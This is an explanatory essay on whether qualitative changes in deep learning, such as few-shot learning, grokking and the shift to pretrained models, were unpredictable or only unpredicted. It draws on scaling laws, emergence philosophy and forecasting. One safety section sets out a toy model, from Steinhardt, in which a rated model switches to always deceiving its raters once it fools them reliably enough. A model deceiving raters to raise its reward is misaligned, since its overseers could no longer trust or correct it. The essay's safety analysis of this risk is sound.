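# Past surprises in deep learning as evidence about future AI models: were they unpredictable or only unpredicted?

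## What is the argument from past surprises in deep learning?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. Several times, networks have begun to behave in new ways after they grew or were trained with more resources, and few people seem to have predicted some of these changes. A number of researchers argue that because growth has changed these systems in kind before, larger models will probably surprise people again. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument most explicitly, in a 2021 commentary and a January 2022 blog post.

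### Training, loss and scale

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, has 1.5 billion of them, and its successor GPT-3, published in 2020, has 175 billion. A training program, not an engineer, sets their values. It starts from random values, and at each training step it runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it.

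Training reduces an error called the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 nats.

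A network with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore measure loss or accuracy on test data that they keep out of training.

How test loss changes as the training effort grows is the subject of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (leaving out of the count those that encode vocabulary and word position) on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and kept about 660 million tokens for testing. A typical run took 250,000 steps, each covering about half a million tokens. Where data and training time were ample, test loss followed a power law:

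$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant, about $8.8 \times 10^{13}$, whose value depends on the vocabulary and how text is split into tokens. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law.

Dividing the larger model's loss by the smaller one's cancels the constant, so each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.076}$, or about 0.84, a 16 percent reduction. The formula gives a loss of 2.83 nats for a model with 100 million parameters and 2.38 for one with a billion. The typical (geometric mean) probability on the right token therefore rises from about 6 percent to about 9 percent.

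Kaplan and colleagues found laws of the same form for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and for computation (0.050). Researchers use "scale" to refer collectively to parameters, data, and computation or training steps.

These scaling laws are curves fitted to measurements. Their discoverers had no solid theory to explain them, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the reason for the power law as an open question. The simple power law also cannot hold forever, because text contains real uncertainty that no model can remove. Later scaling laws add a constant for that irreducible part of the loss, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts.

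Even if we could forecast a model's loss perfectly, we would still be far from forecasting its behaviour. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and the formula, taken at face value, puts its loss some 30 percent lower. Nobody could tell from that number whether the model can translate French or add three-digit numbers. Months before OpenAI published GPT-3, Kaplan and colleagues themselves noted that smooth gains in loss might conceal changes in capability that look qualitative, much as the smooth growth of an economy does not reveal the particular technologies behind it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argues that predictable loss encourages developers to build ever larger models, while the unpredictability of specific abilities makes it hard to anticipate the consequences of deploying them.

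### From four cases to a forecast

Steinhardt's 2021 commentary, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, replied to a Stanford report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). A foundation model, or pretrained model, is one that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The Stanford report defined emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Steinhardt thought this definition better described self-organising systems in general, and used "emergence" more narrowly to mean a qualitative change in behaviour that results from a change in some quantity.

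The argument depends on the narrower definition. Nearly everything a trained network of any size does is implicitly induced, so the Stanford definition gives no reason to expect anything new from a larger network.

He also distinguished emergence from phase transitions. Emergence covers any change in kind that comes from a change in quantity, including a gradual one. A phase transition is a sharp change of this kind, as when ice melts. The commentary's examples were few-shot learning (doing a task from a handful of worked examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights), arithmetic, and broad competence across many tasks. On this basis, he expected new behaviours to appear routinely, some of them quite suddenly.

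The fuller historical case is in Steinhardt (2022), *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. It rests mainly on four episodes.

The earliest example concerns storage. Researchers had discussed machines that learn from data since the 1950s, and Warren Weaver had proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM did not publish its first statistical translation model until 1988. The IBM team trained on 2.87 million sentences of parliamentary proceedings, which would have been hard to use a decade earlier. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars. In Steinhardt's view, cheap storage turned learning from an idea into the dominant approach.

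More computation had a similar effect on deep networks. Simpler algorithms tend to beat deep learning when data and hardware are limited, but deep learning performs far better when there is enough of both. In 1990, researchers could not run experiments on the scale of AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. Once such experiments became possible, machine translation moved from hand-engineered systems to neural ones, and most of the specialised engineering in the older systems became unnecessary.

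The third episode is few-shot learning, the ability to do a task from a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI had never explicitly trained GPT-3-type models to do this, but as the models grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters, their score on a translation test rose from about 5 to about 25 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations).

The last is grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2021. Small networks learning artificial mathematical tasks fitted their training examples perfectly after 1,000 steps while scoring near zero on test examples. Test accuracy began to climb steeply after around 100,000 steps and was almost perfect by a million.

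Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Increases in quantity have several times brought changes in kind to machine learning.
2. People who extrapolated the trends of the day would have missed those changes.
3. Developers are still increasing the quantities.
4. So further changes in kind are likely, including behaviours that no present system shows, and some will arrive suddenly.

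Steinhardt reaches his forecast by induction from the four past episodes and from how often such changes occur in other sciences. In an appendix to the post, he calls extrapolation from four data points "pretty sketchy" and gives the two kinds of evidence about equal weight.

The episodes on the list also differ in what changed. In the storage and computation cases, researchers came to find different methods worth using over the years as hardware got cheaper. In the few-shot and grokking cases, trained networks did something new. Only these two cases bear directly on the worry that a developer will train a somewhat larger model and find an unfamiliar ability in it. Even then, grokking appears after more training steps in a model of the same size.

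Premise 2 has the weakest support. Steinhardt calls few-shot learning unexpected, and Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody trained for it or anticipated it, but neither cites a record of what researchers expected before GPT-3.

### Why the argument became one about safety

Discovering new abilities late matters mainly because some of them can cause harm. In a 2021 commentary, Steinhardt warned that people could misuse AI for hacking and autonomous weapons before anyone had time to respond, and that AI systems could themselves begin to deceive their human supervisors. He estimated that a new capability takes between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, whereas institutions often take years or decades to respond to a technology. The response is slower still when many products share a few pretrained models, because a flaw in a shared model is hard to remove. He concluded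 that work on these risks should start about a decade ahead.

The estimate of six months to five years is rough because it comes from the same few examples as the rest of the argument. The ranges also overlap, since a five-year spread would give a quick regulator time to act.

*Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, a later post by Steinhardt, describes how a harmful behaviour could appear with little warning. Suppose human raters score a model's answers from 1 to 7, and training pushes the model towards higher scores. A good honest answer scores 6. A deceptive answer scores 6.5 if the rater misses the deception and 1 if the rater catches it. If the rater misses it with probability $p$, deception gets an average score of $6.5p + (1-p)$, which exceeds 6 only when $p$ is above about 0.91. So when a model's success rate at fooling raters rises from 90 to 92 percent, its highest-scoring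 strategy switches from always being honest to always deceiving. The model's skill at deceiving may improve smoothly, but observers would see no deception until that skill was already high. Steinhardt adds that the chance of success varies from question to question, so the real change would be more gradual.

One reason for starting work early does not depend on surprises. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda co-written by Steinhardt, mentions "spontaneously emergent capabilities" among its reasons, but it also cites an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75 percent of the most critical decisions for a system's safety are made early in its development. That would favour starting early even if every future ability appeared when expected.

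### Large, sharp and unforeseen

People discussing surprises in deep learning tend to merge three claims: that a change was large, that it was sharp, and that nobody foresaw it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) adapt Steinhardt's definition of emergence into a more specific one, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They infer that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted such an ability, and they describe the pattern as a phase transition, a dramatic change that examining smaller systems would not have revealed. They thereby add claims about suddenness and foresight to a definition that covers only whether an ability is present.

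The inference is sound for predictions made by extending the trend in past scores on the same test. If small models all scored zero, extending the trend gives zero for a larger model too. But some other measurement of the same small models might have been rising all along.

Steinhardt's 2022 post is also inconsistent, reserving "phase transition" for sharp changes but then applying it to all four of its episodes, including the slow fall in storage prices. Usage has not settled since then. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as capabilities that appear suddenly past a threshold, then reports that critics attribute the suddenness to the choice of score. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that confusion about the term has hampered discussion among researchers, journalists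 and members of Congress.

The three claims need different evidence. We can tell whether a change was large by comparing behaviour before and after it. A rise from near-zero to near-perfect test accuracy, for example, is large by any standard.

A change is sharp if most of it falls within a narrow interval, and how narrow the interval looks depends on the axis. The 2021 commentary cites GPT-3's arithmetic as a striking case because it emerged from "only a 30x increase in model size". On a chart that spans six powers of ten, a factor of 30 covers about one and a half of them, so the change can look abrupt. But for a developer paying for the hardware, a model 30 times larger is a separate project, and the developer can train and test several sizes in between.

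Whether anyone foresaw the change is a question about people and what they wrote down, and no learning curve can answer it.

Any of the three can hold without the others. The rise of machine learning, driven by cheap storage, was large but slow, and Weaver had the central idea for translation four decades early. Enrico Fermi's uranium pile, which Steinhardt describes in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, was harmless at 56 layers and potentially lethal at 57, and Fermi knew the threshold before he reached it. Steinhardt does not think that abilities in machine learning are unpredictable either. *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* proposes that an ability current models lack is a good candidate to appear later if it would lower training loss. He notes that this rule fits in-context learning and arithmetic, though he formulated it after both had appeared.

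Steinhardt's forecast that future systems will differ in kind requires only that past changes were large. His warning about slow institutions also depends on how sharp the changes were and whether anyone foresaw them. Engineers have time to prepare for a sharp change if they foresee it, as Fermi did with his cadmium control rods, and people have some time to react to a gradual change even if nobody foresaw it. The danger is greatest when a change is both sharp and unforeseen. The size of the change, its sharpness and who foresaw it therefore need to be judged separately for each example: pretrained models, in-context learning, few-shot arithmetic, grokking and double descent (a later addition to the list, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows).

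## What is the difference between unpredictable and unpredicted?

An outcome is unpredicted if nobody, or almost nobody, stated it beforehand, even if someone could have. It is unpredictable in principle if no method could reveal it except running the system. If past changes in deep learning were only unpredicted, people might be able to predict the next one with better measurements and more careful forecasting. If they were unpredictable in principle, developers can find out what a larger model does only by building and testing it.

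### Emergence relative to a theory

Philosophers argued about this in chemistry long before deep learning. Some held that the transparency of water was emergent because nobody could have predicted it from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim replied that such a claim is incomplete unless one specifies which facts about the parts and which theory the prediction can use. For example, a chemist can predict that copper and zinc dipped in sulphuric acid and joined by a wire will produce a current, but only if she knows the laws about batteries. On their account, a property is emergent only relative to what is known at the time, so it may stop being emergent when theory improves.

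Hempel and Oppenheim also argued that scientists can sometimes predict the first occurrence of a new kind of thing. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict germanium and several of its properties, 15 years before its discovery. Hempel and Oppenheim expected emergence to fade as science advanced, but *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) points out that much of biology and economics still resists prediction from more basic sciences.

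Physics has a similar record. According to *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), theorists failed to predict most new states of matter, including quasicrystals and the quantum Hall states, although they knew the laws that the particles obey. They did predict a few, such as topological insulators (materials that conduct only at their surface). In all the successes McKenzie lists, theorists worked from simplified models rather than from the full microscopic description of a specific compound.

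### Outcomes that only a simulation can give

*Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) distinguishes two meanings of "emergence". A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if those truths are only unexpected given the lower-level principles. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. His examples of weak emergence include neural networks, whose high-level behaviour follows from low-level rules but may be very hard to work out.

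A language model's arithmetic is weakly emergent, since a computer produces it by carrying out specified operations. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the abilities of deep networks are genuinely emergent and that nobody can derive them analytically from the activity of single neurons. But he also accepts that a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input. These claims fit weak emergence and don't support strong emergence.

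Chalmers's weak emergence depends on what somebody expected. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) instead defines a large-scale property as weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's small-scale rules and external conditions, but only by simulation. Its main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all update together by a fixed rule). A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell dies unless two or three were. The R pentomino, a five-cell starting pattern, throws out debris in all directions. As far as anyone knows, the only way to learn whether it grows forever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

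Bedau treats weak emergence as a fact about which derivations exist, so even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to simulate a weakly emergent system to predict its behavior. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* recounts that some critics think the definition can only describe what people are able to know. Bedau concedes that he has no proof that the R pentomino's behavior can be derived only by simulation, and that such proofs are generally lacking. He also notes that it generally takes a simulation to tell whether a particular random pattern will soon produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid. But anyone who has watched enough random patterns can estimate what share of new ones will.

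Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, describes a similar idea in terms of computation. A process is computationally irreducible if finding its outcome takes almost as many steps as the process itself. Wolfram contrasts this with the orbit of an idealised planet, where a formula gives the position at any date without tracing the path. Irreducibility differs from chaos, in which small errors about the starting conditions ruin the forecast. Even a forecaster who knows the rules and starting conditions of an irreducible process perfectly has to compute almost as many steps as the process takes.

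This is less of a barrier to forecasting than it sounds. Tabatabaei Ghomi examines several ways to make the definition precise and finds that they rule out only predictions that cover all cases at once, extend over infinite time, or are perfectly precise. Useful forecasts rarely need to do any of these.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested what becomes predictable when one gives up some precision. They took the 256 simplest one-dimensional cellular automata, grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail, and looked for a rule that the blocks follow. They found one for 240 of them. Rule 146, for example, produces seemingly random patterns. But if one groups its cells in threes and marks a block 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, which always reaches a steady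 state.

Two limitations weaken this result somewhat. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that they knew to be provably irreducible, and they found only trivial simple behaviour in it, which is that one five-cell sequence never appears after the start. They had no proof that rule 146 is irreducible.

### A proof of unpredictability in principle

Physicists do have a proved case of unpredictability. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) studied the Ising lattice, a simple model of a magnet. It is a grid of spins, each of which is in state 0 or 1 and interacts only with its immediate neighbours. Their lattice is infinite, but the same block of interactions repeats across it, so a short description specifies all of them. They asked what share of the spins is in state 1 (the magnetisation) when the lattice has its lowest possible energy.

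The proof turns this into a question about computer programs. Gu and colleagues designed blocks of spins whose lowest-energy arrangement carries out a logical operation, with the input on one edge and the output on the opposite edge. Joined together, the blocks reproduce a cellular automaton, with each layer representing the next time step. Some cellular automata can run any computer program, so the lattice can too. A magnetic field along the first row sets the input. Gu and colleagues also added "magnifiers", large blocks whose spins are all 0 or all 1 depending on one bit of the computation. If the magnifiers are big enough, the magnetisation depends almost entirely on what the program does.

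Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever halt. Problems that no algorithm solves in every case are called undecidable. A general method for computing the magnetisation would solve an undecidable problem, so no such method exists.

The theorem rules out any method that works for every lattice in the family. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that many periodic lattices are soluble, but they also show that for at least one lattice no proof of the value exists. If every lattice had such a proof, a computer could find every value by listing all possible proofs and checking them. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap (short version)* (2015) reports a similar result in quantum physics for the gap between a material's lowest energy and the next one up.

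Neither result carries over directly to a neural network. The lattice proof needs an infinite system. A lattice of ten by ten spins has $2^{100}$ arrangements, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and a computer with enough time could check the energy of each. A network likewise has finitely many parameters, stored to a finite number of digits, and its training stops after a finite number of steps. So we can always find out whether it can add three-digit numbers by training and testing it. Gu and colleagues anticipate this objection for real magnets, and reply that physicists need infinite idealisations to understand finite materials. They may well be right about understanding, but that does not make any finite result uncomputable. For networks, the open question is whether anyone can get the answer with much less computation than it takes to train and test the network.

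### Shortcuts through a training run

Training looks random, but it is a deterministic calculation once the developer has chosen the data, the code and a number called the seed. From the seed, a pseudo-random number generator produces the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In the simplest training method, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

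where $\theta_t$ is the list of parameters after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is the next batch of examples, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Repeating the run gives the same network, provided the hardware also does its rounding in the same way. This proviso matters a good deal. Havlík cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen (2021) that changing one starting weight by about $10^{-10}$ can have as much effect as drawing all the weights afresh.

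Each step needs the parameters that the previous step produced, and there may be no formula that gives the parameters at step 250,000 directly. But as with the R pentomino, the lack of a known shortcut doesn't prove that none exists.

A smaller run can still be a shortcut, because forecasters rarely care about individual parameters. The compute needed to train a language model grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the text, needs about a hundredth of the compute. A developer can train several small models, fit a curve to their results and extend it to a large model that does not exist yet. Kaplan and colleagues did this for loss. Their models started from random weights and the losses still fell close to a smooth curve, so the extreme sensitivity of individual weights evidently has little effect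 on the average.

Like Israeli and Goldenfeld, the forecaster gives up detail to reduce the computation needed. But their block rules follow exactly from the original ones, whereas a curve fitted to small models' results is only an extrapolation. It fails if the trend breaks between the small models and the large one, or if the quantity on the curve is not the one that matters.

### Four grades of foreseeability

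Many surprises will fall somewhere between "somebody predicted it" and "nobody could have". Four grades cover the range:

- *Foreseen*: someone stated the outcome beforehand.
- *Foreseeable with the means of the time*: nobody stated it, but the data and methods then available would have given it.
- *Foreseeable only with later means*: a method that someone developed afterwards gives the outcome without a run of the full system.
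- *Not foreseeable without running the system*: no known method gives it in any other way.

The last grade is provisional unless somebody has a proof, since a new method can always move an outcome out of it.

One event can get several grades, because we can try to predict which new ability will appear, at what scale or training step, and how strong it will be. A pan of milk shows how the grades can differ. Suppose a friend says the milk will boil over, then leaves. The milk is at 20°C when the cook lights the gas and at 60°C eight minutes later. Around minute 16 it foams over the rim, spilling about a cupful onto the stove.

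| What to predict | What there was to go on | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Which: the milk boils over | The friend said so | Foreseen |
| When: around minute 16 | Two temperature readings, which imply 5 degrees a minute, but nobody did the sum | Foreseeable with the means of the time |
| How much: about a cupful | Nothing that day; the cook later experiments with small pans and finds a rule for the size of the spill | Foreseeable only with later means |

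The exact outline of the puddle would get the fourth grade, so the grade depends on how precise an answer one asks for. It also depends on what one measures. Someone who watched only the stove top would have seen no milk on it for 16 minutes, while the temperature was climbing steadily.

### Hindsight and evidence of foresight

People who know how something turned out are bad at judging how predictable it was, an effect called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by asking participants to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the probabilities of four possible outcomes. He told some groups which outcome had supposedly happened, giving each group a different one. These groups tended to assign their outcome a higher probability than participants who were told none did. The effect remained even when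 he asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

Theories can mislead in the same way when they come after the facts they explain. McKenzie notes that the physicists who explained superconductivity already knew the experimental facts, which guided them to the theory, and calls this "post-diction". Steinhardt's rule about abilities that lower training loss also came after the abilities it fits.

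Evidence that someone foresaw an outcome must include a dated statement that was specific enough to be wrong. The number of other predictions the person made also matters, since a researcher who predicts twenty abilities will probably be right about a few. A bet is better evidence because both sides have to agree beforehand on what would settle it, and the loser pays.

With repeated forecasts, one can also check whether the forecaster's confidence was justified. Weather forecasters use the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities stated in each forecast and what happened, then averages these sums over all the forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect, and 2 is the worst possible. Tabatabaei Ghomi imagines two forecasters who each predict rain on six of ten rainy days. One is 60 percent confident in each prediction and scores 0.48. The other is 90 percent confident and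 scores 0.66, which is worse, although both made the same predictions.

A correct prediction or a won bet may be luck. Showing that an outcome was foreseeable takes a method that works on new runs whose results weren't used to design it. Grokking is a convenient test case because it occurs in small networks, which take little compute to retrain. To show that people could have foreseen the outcome at the time, the method must also use only the data and tools available then. Hindsight bias is probably strongest here, because whoever reconstructs such a method already knows which of many old measurements to look at.

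Failing to find a prediction is weaker evidence than finding one. Companies do not publish everything their researchers expect, so "unpredicted" will often mean only that nobody has found a public record of a prediction.

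## Was the move from task-specific systems to general pretrained models foreseen?

In 2015, a team building a program to translate text and a team building one to sort film reviews into positive and negative would each have gathered its own labelled data (inputs that people had paired with the right outputs) and designed its own system around them. By 2021, both teams would probably have started from the same pretrained model. Several researchers anticipated parts of this change, some years ahead, but none of their statements covers all of it.

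### One system for each task

*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) lists the labelled data for ten language tasks of the period. The film-review task had 6,920 training sentences, a reading-comprehension task had 87,599 questions, and English-to-German translation had 196,884 sentence pairs. Each task had its own scoring method, and researchers usually trained a separate model for each.

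Older systems also needed a lot of expert work. Bommasani and colleagues recount that machine learning spread through AI in the 1990s, but for hard tasks such as question answering, specialists still wrote code to turn raw sentences into features a learning algorithm could use. From about 2010, deep networks learned the features themselves. Developers could then use one network design for many tasks, but still had to train it from scratch for each one.

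### Translation, storage and computation

Translation went through all of these stages, and Steinhardt uses it in both his storage case and his computation case. The statistical idea dates from the memorandum *Translation* (Weaver, 1949). Weaver imagined reading a book through a mask with a hole one word wide. A reader who sees only "fast" cannot tell whether it means rapid or motionless. If the hole also shows enough words on either side, the meaning becomes clear, and how many words are enough can be determined statistically. But this was only one of four approaches in the memorandum, and Weaver thought it more promising to look for a universal structure beneath all languages. He had tried to interest the mathematician Norbert Wiener in machine translation in 1947, but Wiener replied that mechanising language seemed "very premature".

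Researchers at IBM took up the statistical approach four decades later. Their first paper, by Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1988), *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*, outlined a method but had no translations to show, because the project was less than a year old. Translations followed in Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*. Given a French sentence $F$, the program looks for the English sentence $E$ with the highest value of

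$$P(E)\,P(F \mid E)$$

Here $P(E)$ is the probability of the English sentence, and $P(F \mid E)$ is the probability that a translator would turn it into $F$. The team estimated $P(E)$ with what was already a language model, built by counting pairs of neighbouring words in about 12 million words of English, with no translations needed. Only $P(F \mid E)$ required labelled data, which came from 117,000 sentence pairs in the Canadian parliament's proceedings. In a related experiment, the program learned that the French for "hear" is nearly always "bravo", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!". On 73 test sentences with a small vocabulary, 48 percent of the translations were acceptable.

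Steinhardt attributes the long delay to the price of storage. His figures match the advertised prices in *Historical Notes about the Cost of Hard Drive Storage Space*, where the cheapest disks cost $138 per megabyte in December 1981 and $9 in September 1990. He says his figures are in 2021 dollars, but the advertised prices are not adjusted for inflation, so he may not have made the adjustment. Adjusting them would make the fall in price steeper and strengthen his explanation.

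The IBM experiments fit his explanation less well. The team had extracted about three million sentence pairs but reported using only about one percent of its data for the translation model. The 12 million words of English would take up roughly 70 megabytes. That much disk space cost about $10,000 at 1981 prices, which IBM could surely have afforded. The team blamed weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. Cheap storage may have eased that shortage by making it worthwhile to keep text on computers, but the cost of storage probably didn't hold back this experiment.

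Few experts seem to have expected the statistical approach to work. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, quotes an anonymous reviewer of his team's first results, who wrote in March 1988 that the approach had been "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950". The team's paper still appeared in the conference's proceedings that year. Jelinek, who led the team, recalls that even its members were "sure" a grammatical approach would beat their crude word counts. People did, however, expect more computing power. IBM had started its speech-recognition work in the early 1970s partly because it worried that customers would run out of uses for faster machines.

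Five years after that review, Wilks (1993) judged in *Developments in MT Research in the US* that IBM's approach had done better than many sceptics believed it could, but had not equalled SYSTRAN, an established translation system.

Statistical systems later moved from translating single words to translating phrases, and neural translation displaced them in the 2010s, as in Steinhardt's computation case. In the basic neural design, one network turns the source sentence into a list of numbers, another produces the translation from that list, and both learn from sentences paired with their translations. Shortly before this change, *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) observed that language research had alternated between data-driven and theory-driven work every couple of decades. It asked whether the 2010s would bring a return to theory, but the field moved further towards data.

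### What became shared at each step

A general model has to share what it learns across tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes how the shared part of models grew.

Word vectors came first. These are lists of numbers that a program learns from unlabelled text, one list per word, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Developers could use the same vectors in many systems, but the rest of each system was still specific to its task. Each word also had the same vector in every sentence, so Weaver's "fast" had one vector for both its meanings.

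Pretrained recurrent networks dealt with that problem. A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and updates a running summary, so its representation of a word depends on what came before. *Semi-supervised sequence tagging with bidirectional language models* (2017) added representations from a pretrained language model to systems that label each word in a sentence. For translation, *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) notes that each half of a neural translator resembles a language model. Its method trains one language model on source-language text and another on target-language text, joins them, and then trains the combined network on sentence pairs. Several layers could now start from pretrained weights, but developers still generally designed the full network around the task.

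In 2018, GPT and BERT removed most of that design work. Both use the transformer, a 2017 architecture that processes the words of a passage in parallel, which makes good use of graphics chips. GPT, with about 100 million parameters, was trained to predict the next word. BERT, with about 300 million, was trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Developers then fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on examples of one task. Nearly the whole network was now common to all tasks. But strong results on a new task still typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and fine-tuning produced a separate copy of the weights for each task.

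Prompting, which GPT-2 and GPT-3 made prominent, leaves even the weights unchanged. For example, a user writes an instruction to translate English into French, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues the text.

| Step | Shared between tasks | Specific to each task |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | Learning algorithms, later network designs | Trained weights, labelled data, often features |
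| Word vectors | One layer of word representations | The rest of the network, labelled data |
| Pretrained recurrent networks | Several layers that represent words in context | Usually the overall design, labelled data |
| Fine-tuned transformers | Nearly the whole network as a starting point | Labelled data, a fine-tuned copy of the weights |
| Prompting | All the weights | An instruction and perhaps a few examples |

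Bommasani and colleagues define homogenisation as the consolidation of methods for building machine learning systems across many applications. In their account, developers came to share first learning algorithms, then network designs, and finally the model itself. By 2021, almost all the best language systems were adapted from a few models such as BERT and T5.

They pair this with a history of emergence, by which they mean behaviour that training induces and nobody builds explicitly. In classical machine learning, training induced the way to do a task. In deep learning it also induced the features, and in foundation models it induced whole functions such as in-context learning. This history describes how much engineers stopped specifying by hand, not how much surprised them. The engineers who gave up hand-written features expected their networks to learn features, because they had designed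 them to do so.

### Who anticipated general models?

*Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) made the boldest early claim, that ideal text compression is at least as hard as passing Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human. A program that gives a passage $x$ the probability $M(x)$ can store it in $-\log_2 M(x)$ bits, so better prediction means smaller files. (This is the language-model loss, added up over the passage and measured in bits instead of nats.) A program that had the true probability of every continuation of every conversation could answer "What are roses?" by choosing each reply as often as people do, and the judge could not tell it from a person.

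Mahoney also tested seven compression programs. The best needed 1.86 bits per character on *Alice in Wonderland*, while experiments with human guessers had estimated the information content of English at 1.3 bits per character or less. When he swapped letters, words or phrases in a novel to disrupt their order, he found that the better programs had made greater use of that order. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), Mahoney added that solving compression would also amount to solving speech recognition and translation.

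This anticipates the training objective of GPT-3 and the idea that one objective covers many tasks. But the argument is about a perfect predictor, which GPT-3 is far from being, and it doesn't let us predict which tasks a model can do when its loss is halfway to the limit. Mahoney did estimate how much training text would be needed. On a web page from around 2000, *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, he compared the size and performance of more than 30 published language models with human performance, and estimated that solving AI would take $10^8$ to $10^{10}$ characters. The 23 billion tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020 come to roughly $10^{11}$ characters, and their models did not solve AI. Mahoney's forecast was specific enough to check, and it was much too low, at least for the methods of 2020.

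Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston came closer to the later technique in 2008. Bommasani and colleagues call their work prescient because Collobert and Weston trained a network on a task much like BERT's missing-word task, which needs no labels. But they trained it on that task and the tasks they cared about at the same time, so they did not produce a single model that others could adapt afterwards.

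The full method of pretraining followed by fine-tuning appears in Dai and Le (2015), *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*. They pretrained recurrent networks either as language models or as autoencoders, which read a passage and then have to reproduce it, and fine-tuned them to classify documents. On a set of film reviews, the error rate was 13.5 percent without pretraining, 7.64 percent after language-model pretraining and 7.24 percent after autoencoder pretraining. The previous best was 7.42 percent. On all four of their main datasets, the autoencoder method matched or beat the best published results, which had come from different methods. Dai and Le suggested that it could serve as "a general model for any similar task".

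Dai and Le also had a little evidence that pretraining on more text helped. On a second set of film reviews, the autoencoder method had an error rate of 20.3 percent with no outside text. Pretraining on extra unlabelled film reviews reduced this to 18.6 percent, and pretraining on 7.9 million Amazon reviews reduced it to 16.7 percent. A reader in 2015 could have extended that trend. But all the tasks were classification, and Dai and Le favoured the autoencoder over next-word prediction, the objective GPT later used, because they thought next-word prediction was too short-sighted.

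McCann and colleagues anticipated how people would use a general model. They rewrote ten tasks as questions, such as "What is the translation from English to German?", and trained one network on all of them. They expected plain-language questions to let a model generalise to new tasks from their descriptions, which is close to the idea of prompting. But their results might have made a reader in 2018 hesitate. Ten separately trained networks scored a total of about 586 out of 1,000, while the best joint network scored 572. Translation fell from 25.5 BLEU when trained alone to 13.7 in that joint network. The approach also still relied on labelled data for all ten tasks.

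*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) found, three years before GPT-3, that error falls as a power law as training data grows. It covered translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, according to *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023). This was evidence that more data would keep reducing error, but as *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) points out, the paper gave no tool for predicting how a specified model would perform. Its curves supported collecting more data in each area, but did not imply that one model would come to serve many tasks.

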